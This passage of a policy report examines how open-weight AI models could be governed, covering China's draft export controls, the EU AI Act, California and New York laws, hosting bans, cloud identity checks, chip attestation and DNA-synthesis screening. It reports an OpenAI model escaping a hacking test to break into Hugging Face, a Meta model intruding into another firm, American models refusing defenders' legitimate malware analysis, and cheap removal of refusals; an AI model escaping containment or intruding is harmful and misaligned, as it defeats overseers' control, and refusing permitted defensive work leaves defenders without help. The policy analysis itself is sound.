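Webster thinks a cyberattack could plausibly lead Beijing to change course, but only if the attackers already had the skill, money and motive to hit China and lacked only a better open model. A demonstration that a model had helped to create a dangerous pathogen could also alarm the leadership. Even then, officials might respond by requiring developers to filter their training data or strengthen refusals, since Chinese rules already cover many stages of a model's development. If they chose refusals, the experiments on open-weight safeguards suggest attackers would soon remove them.

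Because China trails the leaders, its officials also have a reason to wait. If advanced models pose an unexpected danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first, and Beijing may have several months to block an open release. The capability lag thus helps Chinese regulators in much the same way as it helps Western defenders. Chinese regulators could still be caught unprepared if the gap narrows further or if an American company doesn't disclose a serious incident.

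Other observers expect a change sooner. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told the South China Morning Post (Shen, 2026) that China might decide, as the United States had, that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". An essay in Lawfare predicted that criminals would use Chinese models for attacks that embarrassed the Communist Party, and that regulation would follow. In a similar case in the autumn, an attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks. Moonshot AI still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

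Webster concludes by suggesting that waiting for Beijing to close its models may be a mistake similar to that of foreign scholars who spent years asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer. People who expect a clampdown may be relying on a theory of Chinese politics that the open releases have already contradicted.

### China's draft export controls

Beijing began to tighten its oversight in 2026. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS, the options went as far as barring public release. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, says the proposals combined simple licences for weaker models with closer monitoring of stronger ones. However, leaders of Chinese laboratories at a conference in Shanghai that month reported no government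 pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

Chinese legal scholars had already been discussing a tiered system. In May, at a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers only have to file basic open-source technology with regulators. Advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology vital to national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, this ban would cover most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, because finding flaws is part of ordinary programming.

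On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reported that the ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and the "improper proliferation" of technology.

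China's draft AI export controls would simplify licences for open-source exports and exclude technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story. The controls would also not cover foreign use of a Chinese model through an app or hosted service. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the licences for open-source releases as automatic.

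It is unclear how these provisions fit together. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can write exploits, so officials could decide that it contains prohibited technology, or they could treat it as an ordinary open-source release and license it automatically. Public technology is also exempt, so the controls can affect an open-weight model only before it is first published.

Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft came out. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases and for licensing their models overseas. Six days is too short for much hostile fine-tuning, so registration seems closer to a notification than a safety review. It could still give Beijing a routine way to learn about open releases in advance and a legal basis for objecting, both of which AISI and CAISI lack.

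Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. According to ChinaTechNews, Beijing wants to control how its technology spreads, not necessarily to stop it, while a CNAS commentary described a possible shift away from open weights. Companies' behaviour so far fits the milder reading. GLM-5.3 was available to download while the ministries collected comments, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November. But with a registration system in place, the government can tighten the rules much faster than it could without one.

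### When American models refused to help

Open weights can also help the victim of an attack. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the largest host of open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort.

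The main advantage of this use was that nobody had to approve it. A defender under attack cannot easily wait for a company to decide whether a request is legitimate. Also, a closed model held by a company with its own safety committee caused the intrusion. A body that had persuaded every developer to keep its weights private would not have prevented the attack and might have slowed the investigation.

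This is only one incident, and Hugging Face was an unusual victim. Few hospitals or small firms have staff who can set up a large open-weight model in an emergency. The case also partly supports building better closed models. A developer could vet security teams in advance and give them versions that refuse less. Some offer such access to people studying defence, according to Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge quoted by Hall, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. A voluntary body could help by keeping a shared list of vetted defenders, so that a team approved by one company would not have to repeat the process with the next.

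The incident complicates the use of refusals as a measure of safety. The Chinese models that agreed to write exploits for AISI and CAISI were more useful to attackers for that reason, and probably more useful to Hugging Face too. Recording only whether a model complied does not distinguish between these uses. Avijit Ghosh, who works on AI policy at Hugging Face, argues that safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, including an AI agent's permissions and whether it runs in isolation. Organisations can apply these controls to open models as well as closed ones, but attackers will not apply them to the models they use.

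### Releases that developers delayed or withheld

Safety concerns have sometimes delayed an open release. OpenAI planned to publish gpt-oss in the early summer of 2025 but postponed it twice. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the second delay was for more safety tests, partly because nobody can take back published weights. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, after running hostile fine-tuning experiments and getting some outside advice. The second delay lasted about three weeks. OpenAI made the decision itself and could have ignored its advisers.

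Other developers did not have to follow this example. In an apparent reference to gpt-oss, Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. They may also have judged their models safe, but outsiders had to trust that judgment. OpenAI's caution was useful mostly for what it showed about how to test an open model, since the public would soon have had a similar one anyway.

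In an older case, persuasion worked on an individual. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish the weights. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and explained in an essay that he did not want to weaken an early attempt at careful release. His model turned out to be much worse than the original, so the public lost little. But other people could also reproduce GPT-2, and the Brown graduates published their version two months later, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

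Meta's record in 2026 is harder to interpret. After years of publishing the weights of its Llama models, it kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed and, from 9 July, offered it to outside developers only through a hosted service. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that the model had intruded into another company's systems. Because it had not published the weights, it could still restrict or change the model. But Meta had decided to keep the model closed before the disclosure, and it also has a commercial reason to charge for access. Its plan to open version 1.2 suggests that it had not adopted a general rule against open releases.

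Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, apparently for mainly commercial reasons. Webster thinks Alibaba wants to attract customers to its large cloud business. Chinese media had reported a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish all the weights and managers who wanted revenue. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing its top models, while seeking a share of the income from other companies that host them. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed throughout.

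Commercial motives have kept some strong models closed for longer than the safety reviews did. This could help a voluntary body, because a company that already earns money from access may need little persuasion to stay closed. But relying on this would be risky, since Alibaba reversed its decision within months, and a competitor with no cloud business to protect may have good reason to publish its weights.

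### Decisions that leave no record

These cases are a poor guide to how often voluntary review prevents an open release, because when an internal committee decides not to publish a model, outsiders may never learn that it existed.

If a voluntary body reviews 20 planned releases and talks the developers out of four, the public sees 16 models and no refusals, just as it would if the body had reviewed only 16 and stopped none. GPT-2 and gpt-oss became known as delayed releases because OpenAI had announced the models first. If it had said nothing until it was ready to release them, each might have looked like an ordinary launch.

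Companies have several reasons not to say that a model is too dangerous to publish. Saying so may attract regulators, thieves or competitors, and may embarrass a developer that has promised openness. Governments can be just as discreet. The Chinese ministry's meetings with developers became public only through Reuters, and officials may already have blocked or delayed a model without anyone reporting it. Laboratory leaders' denials of pressure are weak evidence, since a company under pressure might not be free to say so.

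Some of the bias is in the other direction and overstates the role of safety. Safety is a more flattering explanation for a late product than poor performance, so a developer may give it as the only reason when it was one of several, and outsiders usually can't check. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice, but the first postponement was not for safety tests, so counting both would overstate the delay due to safety.

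The cases show that review can delay an open release by weeks or months, but not how often it does so. They also include little information about models that a reviewer persuaded a developer to change before publishing, for example by filtering the training data. The Frontier Model Forum could ask its members how many releases their safety reviews delayed, changed or stopped each year, and publish the totals without naming the models.

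## What binding rules can reach

The Frontier Model Forum would have to ask its members how many releases they had delayed or stopped, and they could decline to answer, whereas a regulator can insist. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, obtain access to the models for testing, require changes and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A law like this removes some limits of voluntary oversight, but others remain because nobody can recall a published file or because the developer is in another country.

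### The EU AI Act and open models

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. Its rules on models apply to the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists downloads as one way of offering a model, so the law covers developers who publish weights as well as those who sell access.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. That much compute costs about $139,000 at the earlier example's prices. A model trained only to play chess or transcribe speech would not count, even if its training used ten times as much compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of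 Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page exempts open-source models from the first two duties if the licence lets people use, change and pass on the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission adds that the developer must not charge for the model.

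Many open-weight models probably don't qualify for the Act's exemption. Meta's Llama licence is restrictive, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But the exemption mostly reduces paperwork, and it doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models.

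The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission then decides.

The model in the earlier example, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would escape the presumption. Article 51 contains no rule that automatically imposes the full duties on leading Chinese models of 70 billion weights or more, although Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese article, suggests that it does. But the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power matters now that some leading models need much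 less compute than regulators expected.

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties still apply when a developer publishes the weights. A binding duty could change the behaviour of developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral, which scored badly on risk assessment, more than it would change the behaviour of the Forum's members.

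The notification could also give testers more time than they had with Kimi K3, since a developer usually knows well before release that a training run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Act places much lighter obligations on people who modify a model. They become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 70 billion weights, that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 500,000 times the compute of the fine-tuning run in the same example. Even the largest share of compute that Heim and Koessler knew of a developer using for fine-tuning, about 14%, is well below the threshold.

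If the original compute is unknown, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. For a model with systemic risk, that much compute would cost about $4.6 million at the example's prices. The House committees put the cost of removing most of a Z.ai model's refusals at $4,400, about a thousandth as much. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the changes that matter most for safety are among the cheapest.

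The EU could lower the limit, but Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models in 2025, and most of their makers pose no danger. A much lower limit would burden those makers, and anyone who wanted to strip a model's safeguards could still do it without telling the Commission.

### A developer abroad and an anonymous copy

The Act applies to providers wherever they are based. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and that refusing a request for information is itself punishable. A fine of €15 million would hurt a start-up, but the Commission may struggle to collect it from a company with no money or staff in Europe.

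Its influence therefore depends on what the developer sells there. Huxiu reports that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and built Qwen models into its software for managing products. Alibaba has European customers to lose, so it has much more at stake than a laboratory that only publishes model files.

A developer may also try to exclude Europe in its terms. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, if the exclusion is clear and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company takes on the provider's duties. It would then have to answer for a model it did not train and may know little about. This could lead the company to choose a better-documented model, but the rule does not affect someone who downloads the weights for private use.

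Enforcement has started slowly. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that applies these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect.

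Legal powers also don't guarantee that officials hear of a problem early. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI models' intrusion into Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The strongest power, set out on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. This works for a closed model, but Article 93 applies only to providers, so it doesn't reach people who already have copies of an open one.

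Suppose someone removes the refusals from a published model and posts the result under a false name. The change takes far too little compute to make that person a provider, and the Commission wouldn't know whom to fine anyway. The original developer may have followed every rule. Criminal law still applies to whatever people do with the modified model, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models don't help much here.

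### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws on the most advanced models, and neither exempts open weights. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. Covered developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

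SB 53 contains its own version of marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Because other foundation models don't count as sources, a developer can't excuse a dangerous release by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answers.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, so both laws could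 still face a federal lawsuit.

These laws require disclosure from the companies they cover, but neither lets officials approve or block a release. Their threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, so a strong open-weight model could easily fall outside both laws. Many open-weight developers may also earn too little for California to require a safety framework from them.

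### Banning models that fail an assessment

A government could go further and ban models that fail a safety test. MacCarthy argues that mandatory reviews would have no force without such a ban. Enforcing it against a domestic developer is fairly simple if the test comes before release, because the government can order the company not to publish the weights. For a foreign model, or one already public, he would enforce the ban through the companies that store and run it. American law applies to the largest of these, including Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

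The technology writer Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that people share published weights around the world "in minutes". A ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the model.

Peng's timing is right for small models. A 20-gigabyte file, about the size that fits on a gaming card, takes under three minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would take about three hours. That is still much faster than any government could act, but storing such a file costs money and running it takes several expensive servers. A ban on hosting and renting would therefore do more against the largest models than against those that run at home.

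| User | Would a ban enforced through American hosts and cloud companies stop them? |
|---|---|
| An American company using the model in a product | Almost certainly |
| An American researcher at a university | Almost certainly, unless the law made an exception |
| A hobbyist with a gaming card | Often, though a determined one could find a small model elsewhere |
| A criminal who needs rented servers | Partly, since foreign providers and stolen accounts would remain |
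| A company in a country without a ban | Only if it relied on American services |
| A foreign state's hackers | Hardly at all |

Peng is therefore right that the ban would work best on the people least likely to cause harm. It would have stopped Airbnb from using Qwen for customer service, and it might have kept Hugging Face from using a Chinese model against its attacker. But MacCarthy's case for a ban doesn't depend on it stopping everyone. He points out that governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people break those laws, and he expects a ban to push dangerous models into the parts of the internet where stolen credit cards are sold. Attackers there would have fewer providers and more chances of being cheated or caught.

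The comparison with guns makes enforcement look somewhat easier than it is, since guns, unlike model weights, can't be copied. Copyright is a closer comparison, and people still share pirated films decades after the first court orders against doing so. Whether partial enforcement is good enough depends on the danger. If a model mainly lets criminals attack more companies, partial enforcement can prevent some attacks by making each one more expensive. If one competent user could start a pandemic, stopping most users would still leave an unacceptable risk.

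MacCarthy himself regards offshore facilities as the real enforcement problem. He proposes cooperating with China, at least on narrow technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and making compliance a condition of access to the American market. Losing that access has been a weak threat to developers that give models away. Airbnb, for example, paid Alibaba nothing for Qwen. The threat will become stronger if more of these developers charge large commercial users. The EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Such a body could help countries agree on which models are dangerous, but monitoring alone wouldn't stop people from hosting a banned model.

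An American ban might also face a constitutional challenge. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 government report, records the argument that publishing weights is protected speech, as some courts have found for software code. Others dispute that there is any general right to distribute weights.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

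A government could also require cloud companies to identify who rents their machines, as banks already identify their customers under "know your customer" rules. A cloud company would verify the customer's identity and the source of payment, find out who controls a company that opens an account, and report certain large jobs. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024, including reports on the training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

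These checks work better for training a model than for using one. A run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks is easy to notice, even if the cloud company never looks at the customer's data. Removing a model's refusals for $4,400 takes about 2,200 chip-hours if each costs $2. That is eight chips for eleven or twelve days, which looks like an ordinary order from a small company. Running Kimi K3 for an afternoon would stand out even less. An identity check could still help the police after an attack, and it might deter a criminal who had no false documents or stolen account.

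Identity checks would reduce privacy considerably. Cloud companies would hold identity records for many harmless customers, which thieves could steal. A journalist or dissident might have good reasons to rent a machine anonymously. Checking what customers run would be more informative than checking who they are, but it could expose medical records or trade secrets.

Compliance also has fixed costs, which Amazon can spread over far more customers than a small provider can. Exempting jobs below a certain size would spare most customers and small providers, but it would also exempt most fine-tuning. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law would at least bind every provider in the country.

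### Verification in the chips

The chip-based supervision that Gomes favours relies on attestation, in which a chip produces a record of its work that others can check without trusting the chip's owner. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. The chip records which program it runs or how much computing it does, and signs the record with the key. An inspector can use the matching public key to confirm that the record came from a genuine chip and that nobody changed it.

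Rules could build on this. A chip might stop after a certain amount of work unless it can produce a valid record, or might run a protected model only in a secure area that the chip's owner can't read. Gomes matches five threats, including misuse, model theft and evasion of sanctions, with protections in hardware, software, institutions and legal liability. He finds that none of the four kinds of protection is enough alone. Liability, for example, can make a company careful about deploying a modified model, but has little effect on a criminal.

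Attestation seems well suited to checking for large training runs, such as one that two countries have agreed not to start. It is much less suited to detecting changes to a model that take little compute. The earlier fine-tuning example needs about three chip-hours, so a limit low enough to catch it would also catch a student's homework. To tell them apart, the chip or an inspector would have to examine the data, which would intrude on privacy much more than counting operations.

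It would also make chip manufacturers more powerful. Whoever controls the keys could shut out a competitor or a whole country, and foreign buyers would have a reason to prefer chips without the feature. Gomes wants an international institution to oversee the system, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

### American proposals for open models

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, compared three approaches to open-weight models in 2024, when the strongest were less capable than they are now. The government could restrict the weights of certain models, monitor the risks and prepare to respond, or accept and even promote openness. NTIA noted that restrictions might drive research to other countries, and that the risks would persist if those countries still allowed open releases. Monitoring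 would give the government time to learn, but it would require a large investment in staff and intrusive reporting by companies.

In July 2024 the agency advised the government to monitor open models before restricting them. This was reasonable when there was little evidence of serious harm from these models, but evidence about a published model comes too late to withhold it. Tests of closed models can give earlier notice, though only a body with legal power can impose a restriction in response.

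The House committees' report of November 2026 focuses more on China than on openness. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include building an American open-weight programme, setting a standard for where models come from, testing Chinese models systematically, and barring them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

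These procurement rules are easier to enforce than a general ban, because a contractor that lies can lose its contract. But the committees admit that people can adapt and rename a model until its origin is hard to trace. The rules also select models by nationality, so they would exclude a harmless Chinese model that sorts support tickets but could allow an American model as dangerous as an excluded Chinese one. A milder bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

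Leading AI companies want Congress to give them a safe harbour, meaning protection from legal liability, so that they can cooperate against security threats without breaking antitrust law. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it on the condition that companies that use it commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

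The legal protection could be valuable to a voluntary body such as the Forum, because competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law even when their motive is safety. The independent evaluation would also give an outsider some control over release. However, Moonshot AI and Z.ai would not take part, the schedule creates pressure to pass the model, and the bargain would increase the number of strong open models. It would improve safety most if the companies published older models, whose capabilities had already spread, and customers then switched to them from less carefully tested ones.

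### Which of the five functions law adds

Law adds most to prevention and delay. A voluntary body can only ask a developer to wait, while a government can order it to, as the US government showed when it made Anthropic withdraw two closed models. For open-weight models, the order has to come before the weights are published, and from a government that the developer must obey. For the strongest open models of 2026, that was usually China's government. After publication, bans on hosts and checks on cloud customers can slow further spread but can't reverse it.

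Law can also make measurement and warning more reliable. Anyone can test a published model, as the EU did with Chinese models in October 2026 (Chang, 2026, *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*). But only a regulator can compel a developer to reveal how it trained a model or to allow tests before release. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents also remove a company's choice about whether to tell anyone, though officials still have to pass the warning on to hospitals and others who can use it.

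Binding rules add less to efforts to shape the model itself, because a law can't make developers install a safeguard that nobody has invented. It can require them to filter dangerous material out of the training data or to test the model against hostile fine-tuning, and developers that have ignored voluntary standards would then have to comply.

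## Comparisons with voluntary oversight in other fields

Companies that sell synthetic DNA, make chemicals or run nuclear power plants have tried to regulate themselves, with very different results. DNA synthesis is the closest comparison to open-weight models, because one careless supplier can provide a dangerous product to someone who will misuse it.

### How DNA suppliers screen orders

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order from a sequence the customer sends, then post it. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus this way, without starting from live virus. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for Progress, puts the cost at $300,000 then and the price of the same genetic material at under $1,000 today. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a small piece of the smallpox genome, which was delivered to a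 house in London.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the first consortium of gene synthesis suppliers relied on volunteers and became inactive. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed an automated check that was faster and cheaper than existing methods because no human expert reviewed the results. Critics said it would miss too much, and the companies dropped it within about two months. That November the two companies and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC).

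Members agree to compare the full sequence of every gene order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and to check who the customer is. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* reports that they supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit research institutions and companies doing legitimate research. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) reported that members at that time screened double-stranded DNA longer than 200 base pairs, or letters. Shorter pieces were harder to screen because many harmless sequences also match part of a pathogen.

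The consortium's members claimed about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity when they founded it (Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*) and again in 2018 (SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* (2018)). AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) describes their share only as a majority. But the consortium had just 23 members in 2022, and IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, so only about one supplier in nine belongs. Some nonmembers also screen, but a person looking for a supplier that doesn't has many to try. Market-share figures for the Frontier Model Forum could mislead in the same way, since its members might serve most of the world's AI users and still have no control over the model a criminal downloads.

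### What tests of screening found

EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) reports that a company must show it can screen orders before joining the consortium, but doesn't have to pass another test afterwards. In a 2024 test that Epstein and colleagues discuss, researchers ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them, including 12 consortium members. The consortium disputed what the test showed. A shipment isn't always a failure of screening, because a supplier may reasonably send a sequence to a buyer it has grounds to trust.

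ARI (2026), an advocacy group, reports that several American companies shipped fragments of tightly regulated viruses to home addresses without asking questions. The guide describes how its writers had a short piece of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office. It also says that several unpublished studies, including one they worked on, found screening inadequate. Outsiders can't check the results, which were withheld because attackers could learn from them which suppliers to use.

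IFP thinks many suppliers of synthetic DNA don't screen because they bear the cost while the public gets most of the benefit. Checking a new customer by hand costs about $14, or up to a fifth of the price of a first order, since a typical gene order costs $70 to $210. With AI assistance, the check costs $1.18. The risk is also easy to ignore because nobody is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

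A safety body for AI should keep testing its members after they join. A DNA supplier that fails a test can refuse the next dangerous order, but a developer that gets a bad result after releasing an open-weight model can't withdraw the model.

### Why partial screening can still deter

According to the guide, screening is useful even if one supplier doesn't do it, because a buyer who can't tell which suppliers screen takes a risk with every order. The guide compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did.

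A simplified version of the guide's model shows how this works. Suppose a fraction *c* of suppliers screen, and each catches a fraction *e* of dangerous orders. A buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 1 − *ce* chance of success. If 80% of suppliers screen and catch 90% of dangerous orders, that is 28%. Suppose also that half of all refusals lead to an arrest, and that the buyer otherwise tries again. The chance of eventual success is then

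(1 − *ce*) / (1 − *ce*/2)

or about 44%. If only 20% of suppliers screen, it is 90%. But a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen will almost certainly succeed in either case.

In the guide's more detailed model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, screening similarly had little benefit at low coverage, but the benefit grew rapidly once more than 50–60% of suppliers screened. The guide sets a target of 80% and states that there is nothing special about that exact figure.

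This kind of deterrence mostly doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone can see which models are available to download, and searching for one carries no risk of arrest. It might work better for cloud companies. A customer who wants to rent machines to remove a model's safeguards may not know which companies look for suspicious jobs. If enough companies did so and kept quiet about it, they could deter some people even without covering the whole market.

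### Benchtop synthesisers

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so the user doesn't have to send each sequence to a supplier. This moves production from fairly few companies to many laboratories, much as open weights move a model from its developer's servers to its users' computers. Few laboratories have these machines so far, and most gene-length DNA still comes from suppliers, but the machines are getting better at making long sequences. According to the guide, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

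Manufacturers can build checks into DNA synthesis machines. The scientist George Church proposed licensing these machines and their chemical ingredients in 2004, and US government guidance already recommends that manufacturers screen sequences and verify customers, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. Cryptographic methods can make such checks work even on a machine with no internet connection. Building the checks in from the start is much easier than adding them to thousands of machines already in use.

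Developers of open-weight models have a harder problem than synthesiser manufacturers because users can easily copy a model's files. A determined owner might disable a synthesiser's checks but would still have only one unlocked machine, whereas someone who removes a model's refusals can give the altered version to anyone.

### Mandatory screening in 2026

The US government issued voluntary guidance on DNA screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023. It then tied screening to federal research money, but an executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace that policy. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. It will take full effect in October 2027.

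Anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters with a system verified by NIST, the US standards agency. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers must not run any job that a verified system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

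Privately funded laboratories and companies don't have to comply with the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) raised other problems. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that a buyer could order pieces shorter than 50 letters from several suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, and that people can modify a pathogen's DNA without synthesising it from scratch. NIST may also lack the money to do its part.

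Funded researchers will need to know which suppliers are certified, and that information could help an attacker identify those that aren't. A law covering every supplier would largely avoid this problem. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January that would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House has a similar bill, but Congress had passed neither by mid-November. The EU, Britain and New Zealand are also working on screening requirements.

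National rules can influence suppliers abroad. IFP describes a German supplier that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to encourage wider adoption. The same approach could influence open-weight developers who sell to governments or large companies, but it would have little effect on those who sell nothing.

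The DNA consortium has long asked for binding rules, because its members pay for checks that their competitors can skip. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI developers are less united about rules for their own industry, since a limit on open weights would help companies that sell closed models and hurt those that rely on open ones.

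### Biosafety committees

Biosafety committees in the United States also depend on public money for much of their influence. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has had guidelines on experiments with altered genetic material since 1976. They call for research institutions to set up committees that review these experiments and decide what precautions they need. An institution that takes NIH money for this work must follow the guidelines, generally in its privately funded projects too. A company without such funding may set up a committee, but the guidelines don't require it to.

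These committees review an experiment before it starts, when changing it is still easy. A funder could similarly require a university to review a model before publishing its weights. This would suit specialised biology models, many of which come from publicly funded laboratories and cost little to train. It would have much less effect on Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which don't depend on American research grants.

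### Responsible Care

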